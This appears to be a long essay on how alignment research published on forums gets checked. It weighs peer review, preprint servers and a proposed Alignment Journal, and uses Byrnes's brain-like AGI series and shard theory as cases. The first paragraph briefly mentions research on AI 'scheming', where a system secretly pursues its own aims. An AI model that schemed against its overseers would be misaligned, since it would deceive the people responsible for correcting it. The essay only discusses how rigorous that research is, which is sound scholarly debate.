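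Transformer reports that researchers who study "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, compared some of this work to studies of ape language about 50 years ago. Scientists in those studies read too much into what the animals did. The researchers noted that a small, overlapping group of authors, most of whom expect very powerful AI soon, had written most of the papers claiming to find scheming. They feared that this could lead to groupthink, and wanted more rigour because they took the risk of scheming seriously.

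A later study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), complicates the case for peer review by suggesting that writing a paper does not by itself get anyone to verify the result. None of the ten alignment papers in its pilot sample cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers, the true proportion citing such checks could be as high as 28%, and Navaie coded all the papers alone. The papers covered subjects such as interpretability and training from human feedback, so the lack of checks is not limited to forum posts about the brain.

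Peer-reviewed work on the dangers that alignment researchers discuss most is also scarce. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 2,182 safety papers at machine-learning, language-processing and ethics venues between 2020 and 2025. Only 28 (1.3%) were about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Supporters of peer review can take this as a sign that much important work has never been refereed. But it may also mean that these venues don't welcome such work, in which case telling authors to submit more of it would achieve little. The count is not evidence of how neuroscience journals would treat it.

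Some critics of the AI safety community also distrust the usual academic venues. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Burrell and Metcalf, who introduced the *First Monday* issue containing Ahmed's paper, think a small group of industrialists constrains what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. If they are right, referees at a machine-learning conference would come from outside the alignment community but would still be subject to the AI industry's influence.

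### Claims about the brain

The argument for peer review may be strongest for theories like those of Byrnes, Pope and Turner. Their conclusions are about AI, but many of their premises are about anatomy, what dopamine signals do, and which human traits the genome can specify.

Most alignment readers have no training in neuroscience, so they can't easily test these claims themselves. They can often check a claim about a language model by running the model, but to check whether the amygdala learns from scratch, they would need to know decades of experiments, many of them on rats and monkeys, or find someone who does.

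Byrnes's method of selecting and connecting existing findings makes his work harder for non-specialists to evaluate. A reader without a background in neuroscience can look up the papers he cites and check that the findings fit together. But such a reader can't easily notice a relevant finding that he left out, perhaps because he had never come across it, whereas a specialist might notice it immediately.

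Forum readers may not handle technical detail well even in subjects closer to their own. In *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review*, one commenter predicted that community reviews would not engage well with the details of a work, and thought that typical commenters on the two sites didn't seem to know enough machine learning to judge the details of machine-learning papers. This impression was tentative and did not concern neuroscience. But if it is right, the same readers are unlikely to do better with neuroscience.

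Mistakes about the brain could also spread from Byrnes's theory to shard theory, which shares its premises. If a referee in early 2022 had found a serious problem with learning from scratch, Turner and Pope could have dealt with it before publishing. A forum comment could have pointed out the problem too, but only if someone with the right knowledge happened to read the post and took the time to reply.

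An ordinary neuroscience journal could probably check only part of such a theory. According to the Alignment Journal, traditional journals, including those in neuroscience, often lack familiarity with the alignment literature and the problems behind it. A referee might approve the anatomy but have no useful opinion on what it implies for AGI. Reviewing the anatomy would still help, because the implications for AGI are the part forum readers can best check themselves.

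## The case for preprints and a dedicated journal

An author may not have to choose between a forum and peer review. Someone can post a theory on the Alignment Forum, argue about it with readers, and later put a citable version on a preprint server or send a paper to a journal. But most of the servers and journals that would add something beyond a forum post have rules that work against long theoretical writing about the brain.

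### The work of turning a post into a paper

In 2022 an alignment researcher argued on the Alignment Forum that many of its posts could easily go on arXiv as well. More people would find the research there, and some might build on it or offer useful criticism from outside the alignment community. Early citations would also bring more readers, and so more citations. Publishing at a conference would achieve more but take a lot of extra work. The researcher proposed this only for research that wouldn't look out of place on arXiv, which excludes most LessWrong posts.

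If everything went well, an author could supposedly save a forum post as a PDF and submit it as a preprint in less than an hour. One person with 28 papers on arXiv had never had a problem with its moderators and usually needed less than 15 minutes per submission, though those were presumably ordinary academic papers rather than forum posts.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wrote a post on "grokking", in which a neural network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples. He tried the quick method of printing the post to a PDF and submitting it to arXiv, but the moderators rejected it as a blog post. One moderator, Tom Dietterich, apparently thought well of the content, so people in the discussion blamed the formatting. Nanda was already paying someone about $200 to convert the post to LaTeX, the typesetting system most machine-learning researchers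 use. The moderators rejected that version too, and he gave up for the time being. He and several co-authors later rewrote the research as a conventional paper, which arXiv took and the ICLR conference accepted in 2023.

Another commenter thought the moderators were right to be strict. The commenter suggested that work that took less than 300 hours should probably stay off arXiv, and warned that a stream of exported blog posts would annoy the moderators, whose goodwill alignment researchers needed. The commenter added that conceptual and philosophical pieces should mainly go in the Computers and Society section.

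Manheim managed to get three pieces of work that began on the forum onto arXiv. One started as a post by Issa Rice about why people study the mathematical foundations of agents. Rice guessed that writing the post took less than 20 hours, not counting most of the reading and thinking, which belonged to a larger project. Rice then logged 89 hours converting it for arXiv. Manheim thought he had spent another 20 to 60 hours himself, which brought the total closer to 150, and he was surprised it was so high.

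Converting the post therefore took more than five times as long as writing it. Manheim said a lot of the time went into new text, figures and citations, which he considered improvements, but he saw no value in the more scholarly style or the struggles with margins and diagrams.

Converting all 15 of Byrnes's posts at 110 hours each, the low end of the figures for Rice's post, would take 1,650 hours, or most of a working year. One case is a poor basis for an estimate, and an author would presumably get faster with practice. But the figure makes Byrnes's reluctance easier to understand, and it suggests that putting posts on arXiv is good advice mainly for people whose posts already look like papers.

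### What makes a text citable

Scholars can cite almost anything with an author, a title and a date, including a forum post. But they may hesitate to cite a post because its author can change it afterward, and because some posts give only a username.

A preprint server gives a document a DOI, an identifier that still leads to the document if its web address changes, and keeps successive versions separate. Separate versions are useful for Byrnes's series, because someone who follows an old reference to the forum version may find that he has since rewritten the passage.

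Researchers also need to find the text. Many search with Google Scholar, which indexes academic writing and counts the citations to each item. Its software relies partly on metadata, labels in a web page's code that identify the title, author, publication date and location of the full text. After the essayist known as Gwern added a handful of these labels to a personal website, its essays began to appear in Google Scholar, though Gwern still has to merge duplicate entries by hand from time to time.

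When an alignment researcher complained that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had no easy support for citations, commenters discussed two remedies. The sites could generate a formatted reference for each post, as the mathematics site MathOverflow does, which would be easy to build but only mildly useful, since anyone can type out a reference. Getting posts into Google Scholar would help more, because they would then show up in searches and their citations would count.

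LessWrong still had no citation tool when a member asked for one in 2026. The member thought this was a good part of why policy reports ignore research on the two sites. A maintainer of the site's code replied that a citation button and a PDF export would be reasonable additions, and offered to accept them if somebody else wrote them. A developer had earlier built most of a PDF export before shelving it. For now, forum authors get a stable link and a public date, but must get a DOI elsewhere.

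The member was probably overestimating the effect of a missing button, since an analyst who wanted to cite a post could do it in a minute without one. A button wouldn't solve the bigger problems, which are that some analysts never encounter the post and others doubt that their readers will accept it as a source.

### Byrnes's preprint

In Byrnes's case at least, some readers had found the work and wanted to cite it. He says in *My AGI safety research* that he made a PDF of about 200 pages for them and for people who like to read on paper, because he had met a couple of people who had printed out the whole series.

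Byrnes hired someone to write scripts that turned the posts into a single document, rather than rewriting the series as papers. He submitted it to arXiv, which rejected it without telling him what was wrong. He was reluctant to guess, but mentioned three possibilities: the layout was unusual, with a single column and no LaTeX; the tone was casual, with some funny pictures; and the content was light on mathematics and, as he put it, "interdisciplinary in a weird way".

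arXiv's *Policies for specific content types* suggest a further explanation. They allow books, but a book should contain new results or a current review that would interest professional researchers, and arXiv doesn't usually take textbooks or proposals for future research. Byrnes's series is partly all of these things. It teaches readers with no background, argues for a theory, and ends with a list of open problems. A moderator with a few minutes to decide could easily have taken it for a textbook.

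Byrnes then put the PDF on OSF Preprints, a service run by the nonprofit Center for Open Science. The service hosts servers for particular fields, such as psychology, but Byrnes used its generalist server, which was for work that fitted none of them. The forum page for *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* now directs readers who want to print or cite the series to this version, which has grown to 225 pages.

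The preprint gives people something to cite, as Byrnes intended, but there is little sign that it has brought him expert criticism. Sciety, a website that collects public reviews of preprints, shows no reviews or discussion of the first version of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, and no reader has added it to a list. The activity feed for the second version is also empty. Most preprints never receive a public review, and a neuroscientist may have read the PDF and written to Byrnes privately.

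### Where a theory of the brain can go

The next author with a book-length theory can't follow Byrnes's route because the generalist server stopped taking new submissions on 25 August 2025. According to the Center for Open Science's *Suspension of Submissions to Generalist Preprint Server for Review and Next Steps* (2025), the server was receiving more and more suspicious or poor manuscripts, some produced by generative AI or by paper mills (businesses that sell fake research). Moderating it properly would have required experts in every field. Two months later, the Center extended the closure indefinitely (*Update on the Future of OSF Preprints*, 2025).

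Byrnes's PDF remains online, and he can still upload new versions. The Center for Open Science's *OSF is Changing* announces further cuts, because maintaining the whole platform would require raising $4–5 million a year. The cuts mainly affect the tools researchers use to store files and run projects. Preprints on field-specific servers will continue, and the organisation promises to keep material that is already public accessible, but a permanent record still depends on continued funding.

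arXiv's rule that computer science reviews and position papers must first pass peer review dates from the same autumn. As 404 Media reported, arXiv said that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than lists of references, and that language models had made such papers easy to produce. It described the change as stricter enforcement of an old policy. Moderators had always had discretion over these papers, but had accepted some that were of academic interest.

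This rule can't be why arXiv rejected Byrnes's PDF, because the rejection came first. He then went to the generalist server, which closed to new work two months before the rule. But the rule would make a second attempt harder, at least in computer science, where a moderator could reasonably classify much of the series as review or opinion.

The rule's effects vary a great deal between subjects. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, used a language model to sort arXiv papers by their titles and abstracts. It classed 49.2% of papers in Computers and Society as reviews, surveys or position papers, compared with 5.7% in Machine Learning. Computers and Society, the section recommended to alignment researchers for conceptual work in 2022, therefore stands to lose the most. The loss should be smaller than half, since some of these papers will have passed peer review and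 can still be posted. Elazar and Antoniak also doubt that the rule will achieve its purpose. They estimate that computer science has almost six times as many machine-written research papers as machine-written reviews, because there are so many more research papers.

arXiv's neuroscience section, Neurons and Cognition, belongs to quantitative biology, so the rule doesn't apply there. A theoretical paper about how the brainstem trains the cortex would be on topic. The general policies on opinion pieces and teaching material still apply, though, and arXiv has said that other sections may adopt the computer science rule if they see a similar flood. arXiv has also made its endorsement requirement stricter. Since January 2026, a university email address has no longer excused a first-time author from it, so a physicist or computer scientist who wanted to post in the neuroscience section might have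 to find a neuroscientist willing to vouch for them. That would be a nuisance, but it would at least get one neuroscientist to look at the work.

Biologists have their own server, bioRxiv, where many neuroscientists post. It takes research articles with new data, which Byrnes doesn't have, and according to bioRxiv (2022), its screeners reject narrative reviews, commentary and opinion pieces. The publisher Springer Nature also runs a preprint service, but its help page *What article types do you accept?* excludes literature reviews, hypotheses and theories. Those categories cover nearly everything that Byrnes, Pope and Turner wrote about the brain.

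PsyArXiv, the psychology server, is a more promising option because it is still open and a theory of how people acquire values fits its subject. After a surge in poor submissions, its volunteers began checking manuscripts before posting them instead of afterwards, which created a backlog of several weeks. Some university repositories also provide DOIs. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, has invited Stanford authors to deposit the position papers that arXiv no longer takes. Byrnes works at a nonprofit, so these repositories wouldn't help him.

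An author who only wants something citable can therefore still get it, but getting a purely theoretical account onto the servers that neuroscientists check for new work is much harder. Splitting the theory into shorter papers, each making one claim about the brain, would probably improve the odds with arXiv's neuroscience moderators. But each paper would again take a hundred hours or more, and the author might as well send it to a journal.

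### A journal for alignment research

A journal run by people who understand alignment could remove some of these obstacles. MacKinlay and Riedel's Alignment Journal is meant for work that deserves a more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine-learning conference.

*An Alignment Journal* expects to offer roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. One proposed formula pays $100 plus $20 per page, excluding appendices, and doubles that sum for an excellent review. Referees would earn another $100 for each week they finish before a four-week deadline. An adequate review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would therefore earn $600. The organisers are willing to spend about $3,000 per paper, which they compare with the $50,000 to $200,000 it costs to produce a typical American research paper.

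They admit that paying referees could backfire. Some referees might care less about helping the field if they are paid, others might quarrel with editors over the quality bonus, and outside academics might find the arrangement suspicious. Some government scientists and foreign students aren't allowed to accept the money.

Referees will be anonymous while they assess a paper, as at most journals, but the journal will normally publish their names if it accepts the paper. If it rejects a paper and the authors think the review was unfair, they can make the discussion public. The journal also plans to announce the manuscripts it is reviewing, including on the Alignment Forum, so that anyone can volunteer to referee one. This would let interested people find the work themselves, which forums do well, though editors will still judge whether volunteers have the right expertise.

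The journal's most unusual feature is the "reviewer abstract", which appears alongside the author's abstract. For an extra $300, one referee writes one to three paragraphs on what the paper contributes, where it is weak, how it relates to earlier research and who would benefit from reading it. The author needn't agree with every word but can withdraw the paper if the two sides can't settle on a text.

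The organisers tried this at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, offering referees up to $500 each. They had worried about fights over the wording, but there were very few. The first reports came in promptly, but referees were slower to reply after the conference. One of the resulting abstracts, by Rif Saurous, describes a theoretical model of how AI systems acquire general abilities. Saurous points out that nothing in the model learns, and that it is still unclear which parameter values are realistic.

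A similar abstract would be very useful for Byrnes's theory. In it, a neuroscientist could tell readers which steps in his account of friendship rest on good evidence and which are conjecture, information that an accept-or-reject decision couldn't convey.

Saurous is one of two people Byrnes specifically thanks for feedback on his series after it was first published, so some of the journal's referees may be people who already comment on forum posts. They would read more carefully for $1,000 than for free, but they would not be the outsiders Krueger and Manheim wanted to reach. The organisers hope to recruit widely from neighbouring disciplines, which is one reason they chose a journal over a conference, where most referees are drawn from the submitting authors.

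### Would it take a brain-based theory?

Parts of the Alignment Journal's policy suit Byrnes's work well. The journal is especially interested in ideas that go beyond current AI designs and might apply to future superintelligent systems. It will accept "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong", and it doesn't require strict novelty, so a paper that connects existing findings in an insightful way can qualify. Byrnes had complained that academic referees undervalue this kind of work.

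However, the journal also lists subjects it is unlikely to review for now, including cognitive science. The subjects it particularly welcomes include learning theory, game theory and moral philosophy. Neuroscience is on neither list. The journal might review a paper about reward functions for brain-like AGI as a contribution to learning theory. It seems much less likely to review a paper about which parts of the brain learn from scratch, even though that premise most needs a specialist's attention.

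The organisers say they are keeping the scope narrow because they can only review a field well if they have a good editor in it. They also fear that publishing work in fields with less objective standards could damage a new journal's reputation early on.

The journal is better placed to review brain-based theories than its scope suggests. Andrew Saxe, one of its eight senior editors, is a professor of theoretical neuroscience and machine learning at University College London. He studies the mathematics of how deep networks learn and applies it to the brain and to psychology, including how people acquire concepts. This work is close to Byrnes's Learning Subsystem but further from the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes places the reward function. However, an editor mainly has to know whom to ask for a review, and Saxe would know far more neuroscientists than a typical alignment researcher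 does. With him as an editor, the journal could get a competent review of a brain-based theory if the board decided it wanted one.

Length would also be a problem. Under the proposed formula, one adequate review of Byrnes's 225-page PDF would cost $4,600, well over the journal's average budget for a whole paper. The organisers accept that paying by the page will push editors towards shorter manuscripts, and they may cap the number of pages that count towards payment. Byrnes would almost certainly have to submit only part of the theory. He would have to choose that part carefully, because editors also plan to reject surveys that only summarise and research agendas without a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

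The journal requires every submission to already be posted as a preprint on arXiv, PsyArXiv, SSRN, PhilPapers or ECCC, a server for computational complexity theory. Byrnes's existing preprint is on OSF's generalist server, so it would not meet the requirement. The journal makes exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server doesn't allow, such as position papers, which arXiv's computer science section won't accept until a journal has reviewed them.

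Authors would also have to choose between an alignment journal and a neuroscience journal, which this approach was supposed to spare them. The Alignment Journal will publish the definitive version of a paper, so an author can't also publish the same work in a neuroscience journal. That may not matter for a paper about AI design, but an author writing about the amygdala would give up a venue that neuroscientists read for one that most of them have never heard of. An author could instead send the anatomy to a neuroscience journal and the implications for AI to the Alignment Journal, with each paper citing the other. Each half would then reach the people best able to check it, but the author would have to go through two rounds of review.

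None of this has had a real test yet. When the organisers announced the journal, they hoped to take submissions from April 2026 at the earliest and eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. They later began inviting selected authors and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. By early December, they seemed not to have publicly announced that general submissions were open. An author with a brain-based theory can still email the editors to ask for an invitation.

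## Whether forum readers found the errors that referees would look for

Supporters of peer review doubt that forum readers know enough about the brain to find an author's mistakes. Both theories have been online since 2022, which is long enough to see which mistakes readers found.

### The dispute over heritability

Shard theory drew a 6,000-word critique from outside the alignment field within about two months. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who had also published work on evolving neural networks, posted it in October 2022. He called it a rough draft and planned further critiques based on evolutionary biology, animal behaviour and learning theory.

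Miller objected to Pope and Turner's claim that human values grow out of "crude, genetically hard-coded reward circuitry" rather than being a complicated set of inborn drives. He considered this a relatively "blank slate" theory. It allowed for a few innate rewards, but so did the behaviourists of the 1920s, who accepted that sugar is rewarding.

Miller's main evidence came from behaviour genetics, which compares relatives, especially identical and fraternal twins, to estimate how much of the variation in a trait genetic differences explain. This share, called heritability, runs from 0 (none of the variation) to 1 (all of it). He cited a 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits, based on more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which the average heritability was 0.49. Political values had a heritability of about 0.4, and studies had also found some heritability in religious belief, moral intuitions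 and food preferences. The family a child grew up in typically explained much less of the variation.

Miller also disputed the argument that the genome cannot wire in a fear of death because it cannot locate the concept of death in a particular brain. He said evolution never needs to "scan" a finished trait and copy its design back into the genes, and that if it did, it could not have produced a spine or a retina either.

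A commenter, GeneSmith, had already raised the issue of heritability in a comment on the original shard theory essay. Turner replied that mathematical ability is probably heritable too, and found a paper on Google Scholar that seemed to agree. But he doubted that the genome encodes mathematical skill directly, because our ancestors weren't selected for it. Genes might instead affect how well certain brain regions learn, or how their neurons are initially connected. He expected something similar to explain why biases are heritable.

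Pope told Miller that he was surprised by the "blank slate" reading, and that he and Turner should have been clearer. He hadn't studied behaviour genetics much, but would have guessed that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. He thought shard theory was about how genes influence values and didn't predict any particular level of heritability, though it probably ruled out extreme genetic determinism.

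Pope and Turner were right that a learned value can be heritable. Suppose that people differ genetically in how rewarding they find social order, and call the strength of this reward *r*. Each person then learns political opinions from experience, and the final strength of their attachment to authority is *v* = *r* + *e*, where *e* covers everything else that happened to them. If *r* and *e* are independent, the heritability of *v* is

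Var(*r*) / (Var(*r*) + Var(*e*)).

When the two sources vary equally, the heritability is 0.5, even though nobody in this example was born with a political opinion. The twin studies are therefore consistent with learning from scratch, but they refute any version of the theory in which everyone has the same innate rewards and the same way of learning. Miller had understood Pope and Turner to be saying something close to that.

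Byrnes gave the fullest reply. He found twin studies compelling and often brought them up himself. Miller had argued that shard theory predicts that heritability falls as children grow up and experience matters more, whereas it actually tends to rise. The rise didn't surprise Byrnes. He reasoned that a girl whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing can't adopt them until she hears them, and by adulthood she has encountered many more people and ideas.

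Miller also cited brain-imaging studies showing genetic influence on the structure of all brain regions, including the cortex. Byrnes answered that the claim of random starting values applies only locally. He said the genome sets the cortex's large-scale wiring, much as a programmer decides which layers of a neural network connect to which, but the network still has to learn its contents.

Byrnes also disagreed with Pope and Turner on some points. He thought they used "values" for what he would call desires, and he had complained about this repeatedly. He would not have called the reward circuitry "crude" either. He guessed that describing it would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes. He also thought that parts of his own argument about learning from scratch were getting lost as other people retold it.

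Miller said Byrnes had cleared up some of his confusion, but he still thought the theory neglected what drives such as jealousy evolved to do. He argued that calling such a drive "learned" discourages people from asking why it works the way it does. This is a fair complaint about the theory's scope, and the reply about heritability doesn't answer it.

Some of the discussion was more careful than the essay that prompted it. One commenter argued that the genome, with about 3 billion base pairs, is too small to specify the brain, so the brain must learn most of its contents. Another pointed out, as a good referee would have, that a short program can produce far more data than it contains. The genome's size limits how much irregular detail it can specify, but doesn't show that the rest is learned.

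The critique seems to have had little effect on the original essay. A later post reviewing the theory still quotes the opening of the sentence Miller attacked, with its wording unchanged. Pope had conceded that the presentation was unclear, and a journal editor would probably have required a paragraph on heritability before accepting the paper. Forum readers have to find Miller's critique separately and then read through the comments to learn which of his objections survive.

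Byrnes later returned to the subject in a post on how heritability fits with reinforcement learning. In January 2025, after reading a new book by the behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer, he spent a week on another post. He credits that post in *My AGI safety research* with helping his alignment work over the rest of the year.

### Checking shard theory against psychology

In December 2022 Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, condensed shard theory into nine claims and assessed them. He wrote that he was "not super well versed in neuroscience or psychology" and could not vouch for the claim that the theory describes human values. He said he would like to hear from experts.

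Chan admitted that he couldn't check the theory's claims about people, even though he had read it closely enough to restate it more clearly than its authors had. Other alignment researchers with similar training presumably couldn't check those claims either, whether or not they said so.

The later post that quotes the disputed sentence was a response to Chan's request. Its author, who thanked fellow students and teachers on an introductory AI safety course, compared Chan's nine claims with standard findings about memory, reward, attention and emotion. The author agreed that context strongly affects what people want, but thought the theory left out too much:

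- People learn in many ways besides reward. They imitate others from infancy, and most of the ideas behind their long-term plans probably come from what they have seen or heard from other people.
- Attention works in two directions. A juice box can catch someone's eye because juice was rewarding before, but a person on a diet can also deliberately look away from it.
- Chan's summary includes the claim that shards capable of planning will take over from simpler ones. If a wish to be healthy reliably won, nobody would struggle with diets or addiction.
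- Another claim is that experience shapes values much more than the design of the brain does. But a dog raised with the same experiences as a person would probably still have very different values.

The objection about imitation seems the strongest. Pope and Turner could say that copying other people is itself rewarding, but the example of a baby learning to reach for juice doesn't show how someone would acquire a value by being told something. The comparison with dogs is weaker, because dogs presumably have different innate rewards as well as different brains, and under shard theory, different rewards should produce different values. The objection about attention also only partly succeeds. A mature shard already influences plans through a model of the world, so the theory can partly accommodate a deliberate decision to ignore the juice.

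The post is a useful introduction to what a psychologist might question, but it did not examine the assumption that the cortex starts out random or discuss Miller's twin studies. Two critics had now examined the theory from the perspective of human psychology, and the second did not build on the first. A journal editor handling a revised paper would normally send the earlier reports to any new referee.

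### What Byrnes corrected

Byrnes's series is easier to assess because each post ends with a changelog that shows which mistakes he acknowledged, when he fixed them and sometimes who pointed them out.

One of the clearest corrections concerns the cost of electricity. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 1. What’s the problem*, Byrnes argues that an AGI could use much more power than a brain and still be cheap to run. He originally claimed that a system drawing 10,000 times as much power would cost less than his local minimum wage. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, pointed out the error in the comments. A brain uses about 20 watts, so the system would need 200 kilowatts, which at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost $30 an hour, well above any American state's minimum wage. Byrnes changed the multiple to 1,000, which lowers the cost to about $3 an hour and still supports his argument.

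The same post once listed abilities that brains have but popular machine-learning methods mostly lack, such as forming thoughts that combine immediate actions with flexible long-term plans. A reader asked whether an agent built on a language model might already do this when it plans step by step. Byrnes deleted the whole passage, though he still thought something like it was true.

Readers also helped Byrnes write more clearly. One was confused about when the brainstem accepts the learning system's guess about how good a plan is and when it overrules that guess. Byrnes explained that the brainstem can treat a plan's overall value and goosebumps differently at the same moment, accepting the guess for one and overruling it for the other, and he edited the text to say so. Another reader asked at length what he meant by a "thought", and he reworded his example of a fish choosing between its cave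 and a reef.

The errors about anatomy were much larger. The fifth and sixth posts, from early 2022, explain how the brain predicts the results of its plans and decides which to carry out. In July 2024 Byrnes removed most of a long discussion of anatomy from the fifth post because much of it was incorrect. He wrote that he had been "really confused about lots of things in 2022". He also deleted a section of the sixth post that he now considered mostly wrong. It covered dopamine and the loops that connect the cortex with the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions. He had redrawn his main diagrams several times as well, as he learned more.

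These mistakes had been public for more than two years. Byrnes says the deleted section in the sixth post wasn't needed for the series, and his main conclusions about AGI did not change. But he had presented the anatomy partly to show that his abstract model corresponded to a real brain, so a reader in 2023 would have thought the model had more support than it did.

In the changelog, Byrnes credits only Nathaniel Daw, a computational neuroscientist, with correcting any of this. Daw convinced him that a 2019 experiment on dopamine neurons had a different explanation from the one in the fifth post. Byrnes appears to have found the other problems by reading more neuroscience himself. Across the changelogs of the first, third, fourth, fifth and sixth posts, he thanks only Gleave and Daw for corrections.

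Byrnes had also missed earlier research. In the fourth post he proposes that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, learns to predict signals elsewhere in the nervous system and sends them early to reduce delays. He eventually found two papers with very similar theories and added both to the post in July 2024. One, published in 1993 by Chris Miall and colleagues, already had about 1,200 citations. A cerebellum specialist would probably have recognised the idea and could have told him why it hadn't become the standard view, which still puzzles him. Little else in the series depends on this theory, because some people live independently without a cerebellum.

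Some of the most useful criticism came before publication, as when Herd caught a mistake in 2025. Byrnes doesn't explain the mistake in *My AGI safety research*, so outsiders can't tell whether it concerned the brain, the logic or the consequences for AI. He names six other people who read drafts or argued with him, among them Adam Marblestone, a biophysicist by training who has worked in neuroscience. Sharmake Farah's persistent questions in the comments led Byrnes to write two more posts.

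Byrnes published another important correction in 2025, to a 2024 post about why people like and admire one another. The number of corrections is a poor measure of his reliability because he lists them openly, while an author who never looked for mistakes would have none to list.

### Which mistakes readers noticed

The known problems fall into five groups.

| Kind of problem | Examples | Who raised it | What happened |
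|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and machine learning | Electricity costs; abilities missing from current AI | Gleave; a commenter | Byrnes corrected the figure and deleted the passage |
| Logic and clarity | What the genome's size implies; what counts as a thought | Commenters | Commenters debated the first; Byrnes reworded his example for the second |
| Fit with evidence | Heritable values; a dopamine experiment | GeneSmith and Miller; Daw | Pope and Turner defended their theory; Byrnes dropped the experiment |
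| Missed literature | Behaviour genetics; earlier theories of the cerebellum | GeneSmith and Miller; nobody credited | Pope acknowledged the gap; Byrnes added the papers |
| Anatomy | Long passages in Byrnes's fifth and sixth posts | Nobody credited | Byrnes deleted them after more than two years |

Forum readers did well at finding errors in arithmetic, machine learning and reasoning, which they could check for themselves. Heritability is widely discussed on LessWrong, so it is not surprising that a regular commenter raised it before Miller did. Expert comments on anatomy were much rarer.

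Readers did ask about the brain, but the discussion did not always settle their questions. Under the fourth post, one commenter doubted that innate circuits in the brainstem and hypothalamus could explain the behaviour of newborn opossums, which are born after less than two weeks of pregnancy and then climb into their mother's pouch and find a teat. The commenter suggested that the learning parts of the brain might start with some useful settings instead of random ones.

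Byrnes replied that infant rats still suckle normally after surgeons remove their cortex. He also watched videos of newborn mice and judged that he could write a simple program to reproduce their behavior, though he admitted this wasn't very scientific. The commenter said the subject was outside their expertise. Byrnes himself raised a possible exception from fruit fly research, where some output neurons of a learning circuit receive extra inputs that might let them perform slightly better than chance from birth.

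The exchange was honest and informative, and it concerned the assumption that matters most to both theories, but nobody who studies newborn animals joined in. Byrnes thought a few useful starting settings would not affect his conclusions about AGI, and he may be right. An expert could still have told him how much of the learning system is likely to have such settings, which neither participant could estimate.

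Byrnes sometimes asks for this help in the post itself. In a footnote to *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he discusses whether the tiny worm *C. elegans* has separate pathways for learned and innate responses to smell. He says he isn't an expert and asks any expert to contact him. The changelog for that post credits no reader with a correction.

Changelogs are incomplete. Byrnes may have received corrections that he forgot to credit, and the table can't include errors that nobody has found. The shortage of expert comments on anatomy could mean that few experts read the posts, or that those who did had no reason to reply.

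### Attempts to organise reviews

In 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret set out to give Alignment Forum posts something close to peer review. They treated reviewing as a job, because researchers otherwise tend to comment only on work close to their own. They also wanted to know whether any alignment researcher could usefully review any alignment research. The work they reviewed included a post on how much AI could achieve with vastly more computing power and a research agenda on learning human norms.

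Neither post was about the brain, so the project didn't test whether a careful generalist could catch mistakes about anatomy.

LessWrong also holds an annual review. Each December, members nominate posts from the previous calendar year, review them and vote on which have lasting value. By then, people have had time to see whether an idea proved useful. Authors sometimes add retrospectives, and anyone can point out an error that the original readers missed. But members choose which posts to review, and no editor recruits a specialist if none volunteers. The final vote reflects importance and usefulness as well as accuracy.

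In a discussion about founding an alignment journal, one commenter wanted funders to pay people to review posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and to turn the Alignment Forum itself into the journal. The commenter feared that a separate publication would divide researchers' attention. The person who had proposed the journal described an earlier attempt to rebuild OpenReview, the website that many machine-learning conferences use for reviews. The attempt followed a proposal by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which authors post their papers openly and independent groups compete to review them. The project became too complicated for the engineers available.

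Payment might persuade a neuroscientist to spend a day on the fifth post, but someone would still have to decide that the post needed a neuroscientist and find one. Byrnes does this for some of his work by sending out drafts and emails. None of these schemes would have routinely done it for him.

### How well referees find errors

Forum readers should be compared with real referees, who miss some errors. In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues tested 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. They inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers, sent the papers to the reviewers one at a time, and trained some of the reviewers after the first paper.

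The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training made only a small difference. They were best at spotting that the researchers had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, but fewer than 40% of reviewers who didn't recommend rejection reported that error.

Journals normally use more than one referee. If each referee independently had a 29% chance of finding any given error, two would together find about half of the errors and three would find 64%. The real figures would probably be lower, because referees tend to notice the same easy-to-see errors.

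Referees also disagree about whether a paper is good enough to publish. Peter Rothwell and Christopher Martyn examined this in a field close to Byrnes's subject in *Reproducibility of Peer Review in Clinical Neuroscience* (2000). They compared pairs of referees' recommendations on 179 papers submitted to one journal and 116 submitted to another. They measured agreement with a statistic called kappa:

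κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The first journal scored 0.08, which was statistically indistinguishable from chance, and the second scored 0.28. If two referees would agree on 40% of papers by chance, they would agree on about 45% with a kappa of 0.08 and about 57% with a kappa of 0.28.

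Rothwell and Martyn also looked at scores for abstracts submitted to two neuroscience conferences. Differences between the abstracts explained only 10–20% of the variation in scores. The rest came from the reviewers and other sources. Yet the journals' editors were far more likely to publish a paper when both referees recommended it.

Review committees at machine-learning conferences agree somewhat more often than chance would predict. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS had two separate committees review about a tenth of the submissions. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. About a quarter of papers were accepted, so most of the agreement was about rejections. Each committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted.

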